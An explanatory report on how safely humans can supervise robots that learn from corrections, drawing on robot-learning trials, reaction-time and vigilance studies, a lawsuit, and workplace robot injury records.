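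The operator pauses the policy by holding down a button, so letting go apparently returns control to the policy, whereas letting go of an enabling device stops the robot. An operator who drops the button in surprise would restart the behavior that surprised them. The robot also estimates outside forces from the torques in its joints, and cannot distinguish the operator's push from contact with the workpiece. It therefore has no direct way to detect that it has trapped a finger.

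Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, kept the mouse but changed what the robot learns from it. They treat a takeover as a preference: the human's action $a_p$ was better than the action $a_w$ that the policy was about to take. For its current action $a$, the policy learns to reduce

$$\beta(s)\left(\lVert a-a_p\rVert-\lVert a-a_w\rVert\right),$$

which moves it toward what the human did and away from what the human rejected. The weight $\beta(s)$ is larger where the human's action still appears better than the policy's own.

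One task was to press a bell from above without hitting it from the side and knocking it over. The method succeeded 100% of the time on the bell, and HIL-SERL 98%. The gap was wider for pushing a ball (70% against 36%) and moving a sandbag (68% against 16%), so HIL-SERL's perfect record in 2024 depended on the tasks.

The same trial also compared two ways of correcting the robot. Normally, the operator moved it close to the path it should have taken. In a second version, the operator only moved it somewhere safe. Success on the sandbag fell from 68% to 52% in the second version, and a competing method that imitates corrections more closely fell from 66% to 30%. So the policy learns less when the supervisor only gets the arm out of the way. A developer who pays for good training data is paying people to keep the robot near the difficult spot, perhaps without meaning to.

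Takeovers are slower with humanoids. *ROVE* (2026) describes how two people helped train a humanoid with jointed hands at the Chinese company XPENG. A supervisor watched for trouble and paused the robot. The second person, wearing motion-capture equipment and a virtual-reality headset, then matched their posture to the robot's as closely as possible before the supervisor gave them control. A filter smoothed the handover so that the joints would not jerk. Even skilled operators tended to hesitate or pull the hands back at first.

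The team collected data in three rounds and updated the policy between them. The success rate rose from 45% to 80% for erasing marks from a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread in a toaster. These figures are rough because each whiteboard rate comes from 20 test trials and each toaster rate from 30.

People controlled the robot for 25.5% of the time on the whiteboard task but only 4.53% on the toaster task. The toaster figure is misleadingly low because the operators usually let the robot fail to line up the bread three to five times before they stepped in, and those slow attempts lengthened the total time. A low intervention rate can mean that the robot rarely needs help or that people wait a long time before helping.

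Neither percentage includes the handover, because the team edited out the pause between the policy stopping and the human taking over. Cutting the pause makes sense for training, since nothing useful happens during it, but its length is one of the most important numbers for safety. A robot standing at a whiteboard can wait while someone gets into position, but a walking one may fall if it freezes. The team has not yet extended the method to walking and lists the safety of interventions there as future work.

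### Handing the corrections to software

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, automate takeovers, citing operators' fatigue, inconsistent reaction times and labor costs. Their system, AutoSERL, needs one demonstration. If the gripper strays more than 2 centimeters from a moving section of the demonstrated path, the software steers it back to within half a centimeter. If the gripper gets stuck near the object, the software retreats to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

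AutoSERL took 8 minutes to learn to insert a plug, the same as HIL-SERL with a human. It took 35 minutes to learn to hang up a spoon, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL, and was slower on only one of six tasks. The gripper was also confined to a small space, which for the plug task extended 3 centimeters to either side of its starting point and 16 centimeters down. This is a good safeguard for anyone whose hands stay outside that space, although the arm's elbow may swing through a larger one.

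The automatic corrections are a weaker safeguard for people. They avoid obstacles because the demonstrated path avoided them, so they don't protect a hand that wasn't there during the demonstration. In the main experiments, the software also switched off all corrections once the robot had completed an attempt with fewer than ten. This helped the policy, which otherwise came to depend on the corrections and got worse, but it means somebody would need to provide a separate safeguard that stays on. A person still labeled each attempt as a success or failure.

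*UniIntervene++* tested AutoSERL on different tasks and found that it still needed a human for 14.29% of steps. In one example, the gripper closed without picking up the ring. AutoSERL returned it to the right path, but the robot continued to the destination without the ring. The newer system, in which a second learned program chooses each intervention, can also run a hand-written routine that reopens the gripper and tries again.

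Averaged over five tasks, people controlled the robot for 0.77% of steps, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL. The success rate was also higher, at 89.67% against 83.67%. People and software together still intervened in 56.04% of steps, but software did nearly all of this work.

The operator now does almost no routine steering but must still be ready to react in an emergency. Moving a ring took the longest to learn, at 131 minutes, and a human was in control for 0.30% of that time, or about 24 seconds. For the rest, the human override was still the final safeguard. The remaining takeovers came mainly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. The system also withholds its automatic help at intervals to test the policy, and during those periods a human takeover is one of the few ways to interrupt a bad movement.

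Some developers have concluded that people should keep certain tasks in robot training. *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Huawei Cloud in which a small learned policy corrects the actions of a larger, fixed one. A scaling factor limits the size of these corrections, so the robot's behavior can't drift far from what it did before training. A person decides whether each attempt succeeded, because the camera sometimes can't show whether a plug is fully in its socket. The same person watches for excessive force and can trigger an emergency reset, which also marks the attempt as a failure. The average success rate passed 95% within an hour and a half of training.

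### What the trials report about harm

The table covers six of these trials. "Not reported" means only that the paper gives no figure. It does not mean that nothing happened.

| Trial | Time | Interventions | Breakages | Emergency stops and injuries | People near the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues | 1 to 6 hours of training per task; supervisor hours not reported | Curves that fall to zero | No count; motherboard parts undamaged | Not reported | People reset some tasks by hand; distances not reported |
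| OHP-RL, Mo and colleagues | Not reported | Curves only | Not reported | Not reported | One operator with a mouse; distance not reported |
| PAKT, Johannsmeier and Narang | About 2.5 to 3 minutes for 20 hand-guided demonstrations; supervisor hours not reported | Cumulative measure of 980 to 3,325 with hand guidance | Not reported | Not reported | One operator, hands on the arm |
| *ROVE* | 232 and 270 new episodes; hours not reported | 25.5% and 4.53% of episode time | Not reported | Not reported | Supervisor and motion-capture operator; distances not reported |
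| AutoSERL, Liu and colleagues | 8 to 45 minutes of training per task; labeling time not reported | Automatic corrections, as curves | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| *UniIntervene++* | 29 to 131 minutes of training per task; supervisor hours not reported | 0.77% of steps by people, 56.04% in total | Not reported | Not reported | Operator with an override; distance not reported |

The only statement about breakage is indirect. Luo and colleagues had their robot install the parts on a motherboard, and the computer started up afterwards, which they take as evidence that training had not damaged the components. This test did not cover the other tasks, and a computer can start even if its circuit board is scratched.

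Even a firm report of no injuries would not prove much at this scale. If nobody is hurt in $n$ hours, the usual 95% upper limit on the injury rate is about $3/n$ per hour. HIL-SERL's twelve training runs total 23.75 hours, so with no injuries the upper limit would be about one injury every eight hours, which no factory would accept. Laboratories would have to pool thousands of hours before an owner could learn anything useful from the absence of injuries.

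Near misses are more common, so they would be informative much sooner. Most of these systems already log every command and takeover, and could also count emergency stops and force-limit violations with little extra work. Johannsmeier and Narang acknowledge that they did not log how often their robot ran into its speed and acceleration limits, which would have shown how much the robot relied on them as a safeguard. A rising count after an update would also alert the operator to a more aggressive policy, even if that policy still finished the task.

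The intervention rate is a poor substitute because it combines takeovers that prevented damage with takeovers that merely saved time. A useful record would separate the two, which the operator could do by pressing a different button for each.

### When supplying corrections is a job

In a laboratory, the supervisor is often a researcher who shares the credit for the result and stops after a few runs. In commercial projects such as π*0.6, Ultra's warehouse robots and AgiBot's production-line pilot, supervisors may do the same work for whole shifts.

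In *UniIntervene++*, the operator controlled 76.57% of the steps when a robot was trained to fold towels with HIL-SERL. At that rate, an hour of training includes about 46 minutes of steering with a small knob. The paper's own system reduced the human share on the same task to zero, which would leave the operator watching for an hour without needing to intervene. Neither task is easy to do for a whole shift, so fewer takeovers don't necessarily make the work better.

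Full-body control is more demanding. In 2024, Tesla advertised for people to record training data for its humanoid, Optimus, by walking for more than seven hours a day in a motion-capture suit and a virtual-reality headset. Workers in such jobs can get sore necks and headset nausea without being near a robot, and these symptoms won't appear in a count of robot accidents.

People who set staffing levels may not see this burden in intervention rates. If a robot needs help 1% of the time, a manager may assign one person to many robots. That person then spends less time steering each machine but has to switch between scenes, work out what has gone wrong in each, and act before it gets worse. Every takeover could become harder even if the total amount of steering stays the same. Supervisor hours, robots per person and time between breaks would help show whether this is happening, but none of the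 six trials in the table reports them.

### Remote help inside the home

In October 2025 the robot company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household humanoid, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first US deliveries planned for 2026. If NEO can't do a chore, the customer can schedule a session in which a 1X operator controls it remotely. The operator sees the home through the robot's cameras, and 1X can use what the robot records to improve the policy.

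Joanna Stern tried 1X's robot for The Wall Street Journal before its launch and reported that a human operator had controlled everything she saw it do. The company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that operators cannot connect without the owner's approval, and that owners can have people blurred in the video and mark parts of the home as off limits.

These safeguards give the owner control, but they protect other people only if the owner uses them well. A visiting friend, a cleaner or a child may not know that a remote operator is watching them or moving the robot. The person who approves the session also wants the chore done. A better arrangement would let anyone in the room end the session, for instance with a button on the robot, and make it obvious when an operator is connected.

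As in Ultra's warehouses, the operator works remotely and so may not feel what the robot touches. *ROVE* lists the lack of touch sensing as a limitation even for making toast. Blurring people to protect their privacy could add to the problem if it also hides where their hands are, so 1X would need to show that its operators can still see where people are. Liability for an injury in the home depends on contracts and product law.

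### The lawsuit against Figure

Developers know more about their robots' failures than they publish. A disputed example became public in November 2025, when Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company in a US federal court. CNBC reported that he alleged Figure had fired him after he warned its executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

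No court had tested either account when the suit began, and the reported allegations concern the robots' strength and the company's safety practices rather than online training. They matter here because an incident in which a robot damages a refrigerator but hurts no one would not count as an injury and might not lower a success rate. If the incident happened as Gruendel described it, the public learned of a serious near miss only because an employee lost his job and went to court.

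## Experiments on how well people supervise a learning machine

Most of the robot trials kept a person as the last safeguard, but none measured how quickly or reliably that person would act. Other researchers have measured parts of the job by timing people stopping conventional robots, watching drivers take over from automated cars and, more recently, scoring operators' corrections to robots in training. The results suggest that a practiced supervisor can usually stop a slow robot arm they are already watching, but give much less reason to trust the same person to catch a rare error late in a session.

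### From noticing to stopping

A supervisor has to notice that a movement is wrong, judge that it is dangerous, and reach the stop button. Then the machine has to come to rest. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, gave each of the human steps its own time. An arm at distance $d$ that approaches at speed $v$ arrives after $d/v$ seconds. If we add the machine's stopping time to their model, the supervisor can be sure of preventing contact only if

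$$T_{\text{notice}}+T_{\text{judge}}+T_{\text{reach}}+T_{\text{stop}}<\frac{d}{v}.$$

In a pilot experiment, nine men watched a robot arm move to a target and back 20 to 30 times, and hit an emergency button if it overshot, which it did three times. They took about 0.40 seconds to press it when the arm moved at 15 centimeters a second and 0.25 seconds when it moved at 45, because a faster overshoot was easier to see. The faster arm still traveled further before it stopped, 10.9 centimeters compared with 6.

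These times are close to a best case, since the men had practiced and knew what kind of error to expect. Helander and colleagues also cite a Japanese experiment in which people pressed a button to raise an arm and it came toward them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to react, and someone two standard deviations slower would have taken 1.42 seconds. In 1.42 seconds, an arm moving at 14 centimeters a second travels almost 20 centimeters, which is about how close it may be to the face of a worker programming it.

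Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed 12 men from lifting a hand to pressing the stop button and found averages of 0.11 to 0.17 seconds, depending on the button's size and position. A better button saves only a few hundredths of a second, so most of the variation in stopping time probably comes from how quickly people notice and judge the movement. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, found that an arm traveled further before people stopped it when their task was more demanding, the light was poor or the movement began at the edge of their vision. The packing-line operator's task is demanding because they also have to judge each box.

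All these arms were slow. ManualsLib's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance*, a page from the manual of an arm that lifts 6 kilograms, gives test results for joints turning at 180 degrees a second. At that speed, the tip of an arm one meter long moves at 3.1 meters a second. It would travel almost 80 centimeters during the shortest average reaction time in the 1987 experiment, before the brakes began to work.

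Drivers take longer to respond, partly because they may be doing something else. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 papers on takeovers from automated cars. It measures takeover time from the car's request for help to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis it cites covered 520 cases from the literature and found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers that averaged 1.14 seconds, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that real cars and simulators give different results. In most studies, a minority of drivers take much longer than the average.

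| Part of the takeover | Measured time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Typically 0.05 to 0.2 seconds | General range cited by Helander and colleagues |
| Judging | No separate measurement | |
| Reaching the button | 0.11 to 0.17 seconds | 12 men, Collins |
| Noticing to pressing, expected error | 0.25 to 0.40 seconds | 9 men, Helander and colleagues |
| Noticing to pressing, surprising error | 0.53 seconds on average | Japanese experiment cited by Helander and colleagues |
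| Request to first deliberate input, car | 1.14 or 2.72 seconds on average | Two data sets in Liang and colleagues |
| Machine stopping | Varies with speed, reach and load | Manufacturers' tests |

The reaction times in the car studies are measured from a request to take over. A supervisor training a robot usually gets no such request, so their reaction time also includes the time they need to realize that something is wrong.

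### What eight people did when they corrected a robot

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied the corrections people make. Eight people familiar with remote control each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. They watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. People controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps across the 24 runs.

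To score the corrections, the team trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how much each action helped to finish the task. By this measure, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. Judged as a whole, 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from finishing than when the human stepped in. People did better when they demonstrated a task from the beginning, perhaps because a takeover starts from an awkward position that they didn't choose.

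The score behind these figures counts only progress toward finishing the task, so they do not show a 30% to 48% failure rate at preventing harm. Pulling the arm away from a colleague's hand, for example, would lower the score. Some of the gap also came from differences in strategy, such as grasping an object from the left when the final policy tended to grasp it from the right, and the reference values are learned estimates. The figures are better evidence about teaching. They support the argument in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) that even expert operators make mistakes and that a policy that simply imitates them may end up worse.

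The more worrying result for safety is that people tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled or gone backward over the preceding steps. Its individual actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. On held-out test data, a model that looked for stalls identified 61% of the steps at which people intervened, compared with 45% for a model that looked for bad individual actions. Both models raised many false alarms.

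Liu and colleagues, who designed AutoSERL's automatic corrections, had drawn up a similar list from watching HIL-SERL's operators. The operators stepped in when the arm hovered in one place, drifted away from its target, got stuck or risked hitting an obstacle. Only the last kind of intervention is clearly protective. An operator who has learned to look for stalls may react late when the arm moves quickly and without pausing through the space where a colleague is standing.

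### When a safe correction is poor training data

If a colleague reaches for a box flap just as the chain is about to snag, stopping the arm at once protects the colleague but teaches the policy nothing about handling the chain. An operator who lets the arm continue until the chain catches, then frees it neatly, provides an excellent example of recovery but leaves little safety margin if the arm does something unexpected.

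*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an expert takes over too early. The simulated robot could open a drawer but had trouble grasping an object in an unfamiliar position. An expert who took over at the start spent much of each demonstration opening the drawer, which the robot could already do. After training on those demonstrations, the robot succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 78% after training on the same number of expert actions from an expert who waited until step 80.

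Waiting too long to take over can also make the machine learn less well. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) explains this with a vehicle drifting off its path. A person who takes over just before it hits a tree shows it how to avoid trees, but not how to stay on the path. In the paper's test with a simulated humanoid, a policy trained on late takeovers ended its runs early about three times as often as one trained on the same amount of data from prompt takeovers. In both experiments a program played the expert, which allowed precise control of the timing, but neither tested whether a person could take over at the right moment.

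Teaching works best shortly before the part of the task that the policy can't do. Stepping in earlier is often safer, so paying operators for good data also encourages them to wait.

Experience may also make people slower to intervene. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and let them intervene once in each of four scenarios. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate users and the 5 experienced ones, who gave the robot time to free itself. Waiting was sensible in a tunnel, where a stuck robot hurts nobody, but beside a robot arm it uses up the time in the inequality above. When people supervised simulated cars in the study by Zhu and colleagues, some waited to see whether the car would recover, some didn't react in time,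 and some took control too late to prevent a crash.

### Why supervision gets harder as the policy improves

People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call vigilance decline. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people monitor the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. Detection fell steeply and reactions slowed as the drive went on.

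Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up with 60 licensed drivers, who watched for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at intersections or were intruding into their lane. They didn't have to steer or brake. Their accuracy dropped by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes it was at best close to 88%, so the 95% detection rate used for an alert supervisor in the earlier residual-risk calculation was probably too high, at least for hazards this subtle.

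DeLucia suggested that drivers may become complacent as they get used to the car doing the driving. Automation complacency means checking a machine less because it has worked well so far. It is easily confused with vigilance decline, which comes from the effort of watching rather than from trust. The drivers in the 2018 experiment found monitoring demanding and stressful, which sounds more like vigilance decline. Wohleber (2019) studied people supervising several simulated drones and found that they depended less on the automation for one task as time passed, whereas growing complacency would have led them to depend on it more. Warning operators not to trust the robot may therefore not be enough, because someone who distrusts it can still get tired from watching it.

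Rarity makes errors harder to catch even for a supervisor who never tires. Helander and colleagues described the judging step with signal detection theory, in which every movement looks alarming to some degree and the supervisor stops the robot when the alarm passes a threshold. Let $p$ be the share of movements that are dangerous. In a simplified form, the supervisor who wants the lowest total cost should stop the robot only when what they see is at least $\beta$ times as likely to come from a dangerous movement as from a safe one, where

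$$\beta=\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a needless stop}}{\text{cost of a miss}}.$$

As the policy improves, $p$ falls and $\beta$ rises, so the same supervisor needs stronger evidence before stopping the robot. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. A miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, and dangerous movements look on average three standard deviations more alarming than safe ones. In the last row, the remaining errors are also subtler, so the gap is only two standard deviations.

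| Stage of training | Dangerous movements per 1,000 | Share the supervisor misses | Missed per 1,000 movements | Safe movements stopped needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 1.1% | 1.1 | 24% |
| Late, errors as visible as before | 1 | 23% | 0.23 | 1.2% |
| Late, errors harder to see | 1 | 56% | 0.56 | 1.6% |

The policy has become 100 times safer, but the number of dangerous movements that nobody stops has fallen by a factor of less than five, or only by half if the remaining errors are subtler. Real supervisors would probably shift their thresholds less than this, because people tend to choose less extreme thresholds than the theory recommends. But Helander and colleagues warn that pressure to keep the line moving raises the threshold further. The owner applies that pressure, while the supervisor and anyone nearby bear the physical risk of a missed dangerous movement.

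The errors that remain later in training are likely to be subtler, because training removes the obvious ones first. Zhu and colleagues also expected supervisors' attention to slip as the policy improved, and modelled this in their experiments by allowing more error before each takeover.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Driver monitoring uses a camera to check whether the supervisor is looking at the road or the robot. It would help against distraction like that in the Tempe crash, when the safety driver was looking at a phone. But the drivers in the simulator missed hazards even though they had nothing to do except watch for them, and a camera can't confirm that someone has understood what they see.

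Shorter shifts address the decline more directly, but they would have to be much shorter than most employers have in mind, because accuracy fell within 40 minutes. Cutting an eight-hour shift to four, with no breaks, would not prevent that early decline. If accuracy drops steadily from 88% to 70% over the 40 minutes, the supervisor misses 21% of hazards on average. Changing supervisors every ten minutes would reduce this to about 14% at best, if each one came back fully rested. Handovers would also add risk, because the new supervisor has to find out what the policy has been doing.

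A second supervisor helps to the extent that the two miss different things. If each independently misses 20% of hazards, both miss only 4%. If the second misses half of the hazards that the first misses, both miss 10%. Two supervisors standing side by side are likely to miss the same things, and each may relax because the other is watching. Giving them different jobs seems more promising. In the humanoid trials at XPENG, one person watched for trouble and another made the corrections. A watcher who isn't responsible for the training data has no reason to let an error develop. However, the owner or developer has to pay two wages, and the robot could also hit the second person if they stand close to it.

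The formula for $\beta$ suggests another remedy, planting harmless errors so that errors are less rare. A remote operator could see an occasional staged fault on the screen and get credit for stopping it. The employer could also measure the operator's catch rate for each hour of the shift. Staging faults with a real arm while someone is within reach would be a bad idea.

Machines that ask for help are the remedy researchers have developed furthest. Zhao and colleagues' robot requests a takeover when its internal representation of the scene differs too much from those in successful demonstrations. On their measure of how well an alarm singles out failing attempts, where 100% is perfect, the method beat the alternatives in 13 of 15 simulated settings. Its scores ranged from 61.3% to 100%, so an owner could rely on it much more for some tasks and policies than for others. Because it detects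 scenes that look unfamiliar, it may miss a hand outside the cameras' view.

The system also times its requests for help primarily to aid learning. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the system requests help earlier next time. If the expert does roughly what the policy would have done, it requests help later. This saves expert time, but the rule can treat a comfortably early request as unnecessary. An owner who wants protection should keep a separate alarm that training cannot delay.

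Part of the appeal of a machine that asks a person to take over is that nobody has to watch it continuously, so the person who gets the request may well be doing something else. Drivers' takeover times are then a better guide to how quickly that person will respond than the 0.25 to 0.40 seconds measured in men who were watching a robot arm. Liang and colleagues conclude that a longer warning improves takeovers up to a point, after which people may treat the requests as false alarms. They recommend adapting the warning time to the driver and the situation, but say such methods need more research.

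Showing people what the robot is about to do could give them time to intervene without relying on an alarm. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the operator wears a headset that draws the gripper's planned path over the real workspace. Average success on four real tasks rose from 44.0% to 70.3% with one type of policy and from 57.8% to 76.9% with another, compared with a standard method in which people react to what the robot has already done. The new method also changed how the policies were trained on the corrections, so the preview does not account for all of the improvement. Policies trained on these early corrections made about a tenth as many needless recovery movements.

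The preview is a weaker safeguard than it looks. It covers the next 1.5 seconds, which would be enough for the average person in the Japanese experiment and barely enough for a slow one. But the robot makes a new plan every half second, so the path drawn beyond the first half second may change. The headset shows the planned path of the gripper's tips but not of the elbow, which can also hit someone. Letting go of the takeover trigger also returns control to the policy, as with the hand-guided arm at NVIDIA. Still, the preview shows the operator what motion the newest version of a policy has planned.

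### What a simulator leaves out

Nobody in these experiments was in real danger. Collins put his participants behind a four-foot-high plywood barrier, out of the arm's reach. Real danger might frighten a supervisor into stopping the robot sooner, freezing, or standing further back, where they are safer but see less. A simulator can't show which of these reactions is most common, or how a supervisor behaves in the week after a robot has injured a colleague.

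The experiments only partly cover fatigue. A 40-minute drive shows that attention declines early, but it doesn't show the effect of a full shift, a night shift or six months in the same job. The participants also had no production target and no manager asking why they had stopped the line.

Even within driving research, the link between the laboratory and the road is weaker than one would expect from the number of studies. Cabrall (2016) found little overlap between the classic experiments on vigilance decline and the tasks researchers use to study vigilance in drivers. Cabrall also found major differences between simulator and road studies in instructions and conditions. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues tested a detection task on real roads because nobody had shown that it measured vigilance accurately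 in partially automated cars.

Hazards are also far too frequent in laboratory experiments. The nine men in the 1987 experiment saw an overshoot in roughly one of every seven to ten movements, whereas a packing robot late in training might make one dangerous movement a week. Reproducing that rate is impractical because a volunteer would have to sit in a laboratory for a month for researchers to time four reactions. The published catch rates and reaction times therefore probably overstate how well people supervise a machine once successful training has made dangerous movements rare.

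## Injury records and compensation claims from workplaces with robots

Records of real accidents cover decades of ordinary work by people with production targets, so they avoid the artificial hazards of laboratory studies. Their main weakness is that few, if any, of the robots were learning, so they apply to learning robots only by analogy. Many of the deaths happened while someone was clearing a jam or fixing a fault, which is much like what people do between training attempts. Robots also seem to have lowered injury rates overall, though those who benefited aren't always the people who were hurt.

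### How researchers found the cases

The coding system for US workplace deaths had no separate code for robots, so Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched written descriptions of accidents for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot had played a part. The descriptions came from a federal census of deaths at work, which draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents. Layne found 41 deaths. The true number is probably higher, because the search would have missed descriptions that used only a word like "manipulator".

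Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot-related accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the reports that employers send to OSHA when an injury leads to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of these accidents and 66 injuries, mostly amputated fingers and broken bones in the head and torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and led to 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. The reports cover only 32 of 54 US states and territories because the rest run their own safety programs (*Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*). The missing states include Michigan, which tied with Ohio for the most deaths in Layne's count.

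*Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of records. A keyword search of claims to Ohio's state insurance fund produced 2,399 candidates. Three reviewers read each one and judged how likely it was to involve a robot, which left 1,076.

Two collections of accidents from outside the US give more detail about what people were doing when they got hurt. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) summarizes an early Swedish series of 36 accidents. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analyzes 369 accidents in South Korea.

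| Collection | Cases | Place and period | What qualifies as a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 41 deaths | US, 1992–2017 | A death at work involving a robot |
| Sanders and colleagues | 77 accidents | Part of the US, 2015–2022 | A hospital stay, amputation or lost eye |
| Suresh and colleagues | 1,076 claims | Ohio, 2001–2020 | A claim to the state fund |
| Swedish series | 36 accidents | Sweden, published 1984 | An injury |
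| Lee and colleagues | 369 accidents | South Korea, 2009–2019 | An injury in official accident records |

The totals can't be added, because one accident may appear in several collections, and each collection misses cases that another includes. Layne found six robot deaths in Ohio between 1992 and 2017, but only one of the Ohio claims from 2001 to 2020 was for a death. The different years may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that large car plants are among the heaviest users of robots, and most very large employers in Ohio insure themselves and so don't appear in the state fund.

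None of the five collections records how many hours people spent near robots, so they can't give an hourly risk of injury. They also don't record whether a robot was learning. Layne judged that most of his cases involved traditional industrial robots, and the Swedish accidents happened before anyone was training robots the way the packing-line operator does.

### Repair, set-up and normal running

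In 32 of Layne's 41 descriptions, the robot struck or otherwise touched the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened while someone was doing maintenance on the robot, and in 12 of these the job was unjamming the robot, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Maintenance was involved in 8 of 19 deaths in the first half of the period and 16 of 22 in the second, but the increase may only reflect better reporting, because the descriptions also became more detailed.

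Nonfatal injuries are split more evenly than deaths between normal operation and work such as repair and set-up. In the Swedish series, 15 of the 36 accidents happened during repair, programming or set-up and 14 during normal operation. In South Korea, 43% happened during maintenance, 11% during installation or preparation, and 46% while the robot was in operation.

The robot industry often describes the pattern more strongly than this. In the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, a standards director for the industry says that serious injuries are very unlikely during production. The disagreement is partly about what counts as production. Lee and colleagues found that most of the accidents "in operation" happened during abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. A standards committee might reasonably class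 such jobs as troubleshooting, but people on a busy line do them as part of their normal work.

The Swedish numbers also look different once hours come into it. Suppose repair, programming and set-up took up a share $h$ of the robots' running time. The accident rate per hour during that work, divided by the rate in normal operation, would be

$$\frac{15/h}{14/(1-h)}.$$

If the work took up 20% of hours, it was about 4 times as dangerous per hour as normal operation, and if it took up 5%, about 20 times. Nobody recorded the hours, so the true ratio is unknown, but it is probably well above 1.

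This calculation counts the robot's hours, not the hours people spent within its reach. Fences keep people away from many robots during normal operation, but someone programming or repairing a robot often has to stand beside it. That closeness alone could make set-up look dangerous. If so, training by human feedback is likely to be dangerous too, because it also puts people near a moving robot. The risk may even be higher, since a conventional programmer usually has a low speed limit and an enabling device, and the packing-line operator may have neither.

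Clearing jams is the closest match to online training, because people resetting the scene between attempts also reach into the robot's space. For this kind of work on conventional robots, Layne recommends shutting off the power completely and locking the switch so that nobody can restore it. This would be impractical at the pace of Luo and colleagues' Jenga training, where it would have to be done 500 times in 75 minutes. Developers need another reliable way to hold the arm still during resets, and they should describe it when they publish their results.

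### A death inside a guarded work area

On Saturday, July 21, 1984, a 34-year-old operator at a Michigan die-casting company entered the work area of a running robot. He had 15 years' experience and had finished a one-week robot course three weeks earlier. His colleagues considered him one of the best at working with the plant's two robots. The plant ran around the clock, and its employees had been working six days a week, sometimes seven.

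The robot took a hot casting out of a machine, dipped it in a tank and put it into a press. It ran a fixed 27-step program that took about a minute. A safety rail with an interlocked gate separated the robot from the operators. The company had also installed a steel "safety pole" to limit the arm if it moved erratically.

Sanderson and colleagues, who investigated the death for the US government's workplace safety research institute, could not establish why the operator went in. He had an air hose with him, so he may have been clearing scrap metal from the floor. According to CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), another employee usually did that job while the robot was on hold. The operator may have climbed over or through the rail, or walked around it. There was a 32-inch gap, about the width of a doorway, between the gate and the casting machine, and a 19-inch gap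 at the other end.

The back of the robot swung round and pinned the worker against the safety pole. The robot stalled before finishing its movement but kept pressing on his chest. The operator of the next machine couldn't see him and came to look only after hearing the air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Co-workers tried several times to move the robot with its handheld controller but failed. The director of manufacturing freed him using a second controller from another robot. He died five days later of brain damage caused by cardiac arrest.

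Sanderson and colleagues wrote that the man's own behavior may have been the major factor, since his trainers had told him not to enter and his co-workers had warned him about it. But he could not have entered through the gap if the company had closed it, and the pole that crushed him was there as a safeguard. The CDC noted that neither he nor his co-workers seemed to have recognized the danger between the pole and the back of the robot. The company later replaced the rail with a chain-link fence that covered the gaps.

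The interlock may have worked perfectly. It could stop the robot only if someone opened the gate, and the worker apparently got in another way. An owner can't find a gap beside a gate by testing the gate's switch, however often.

His confidence probably came from watching the same cycle repeat many times, minute after minute. A supervisor training a robot can develop similar confidence with less justification, because the policy changes during the session. The rescue is also relevant to training because a supervisor pinned by a learning robot may be unable to reach the control that stops it. Someone else needs to be close enough to notice and know how to release the arm. This is a reason to be wary of one person training a robot alone at night, however good the interlocks are.

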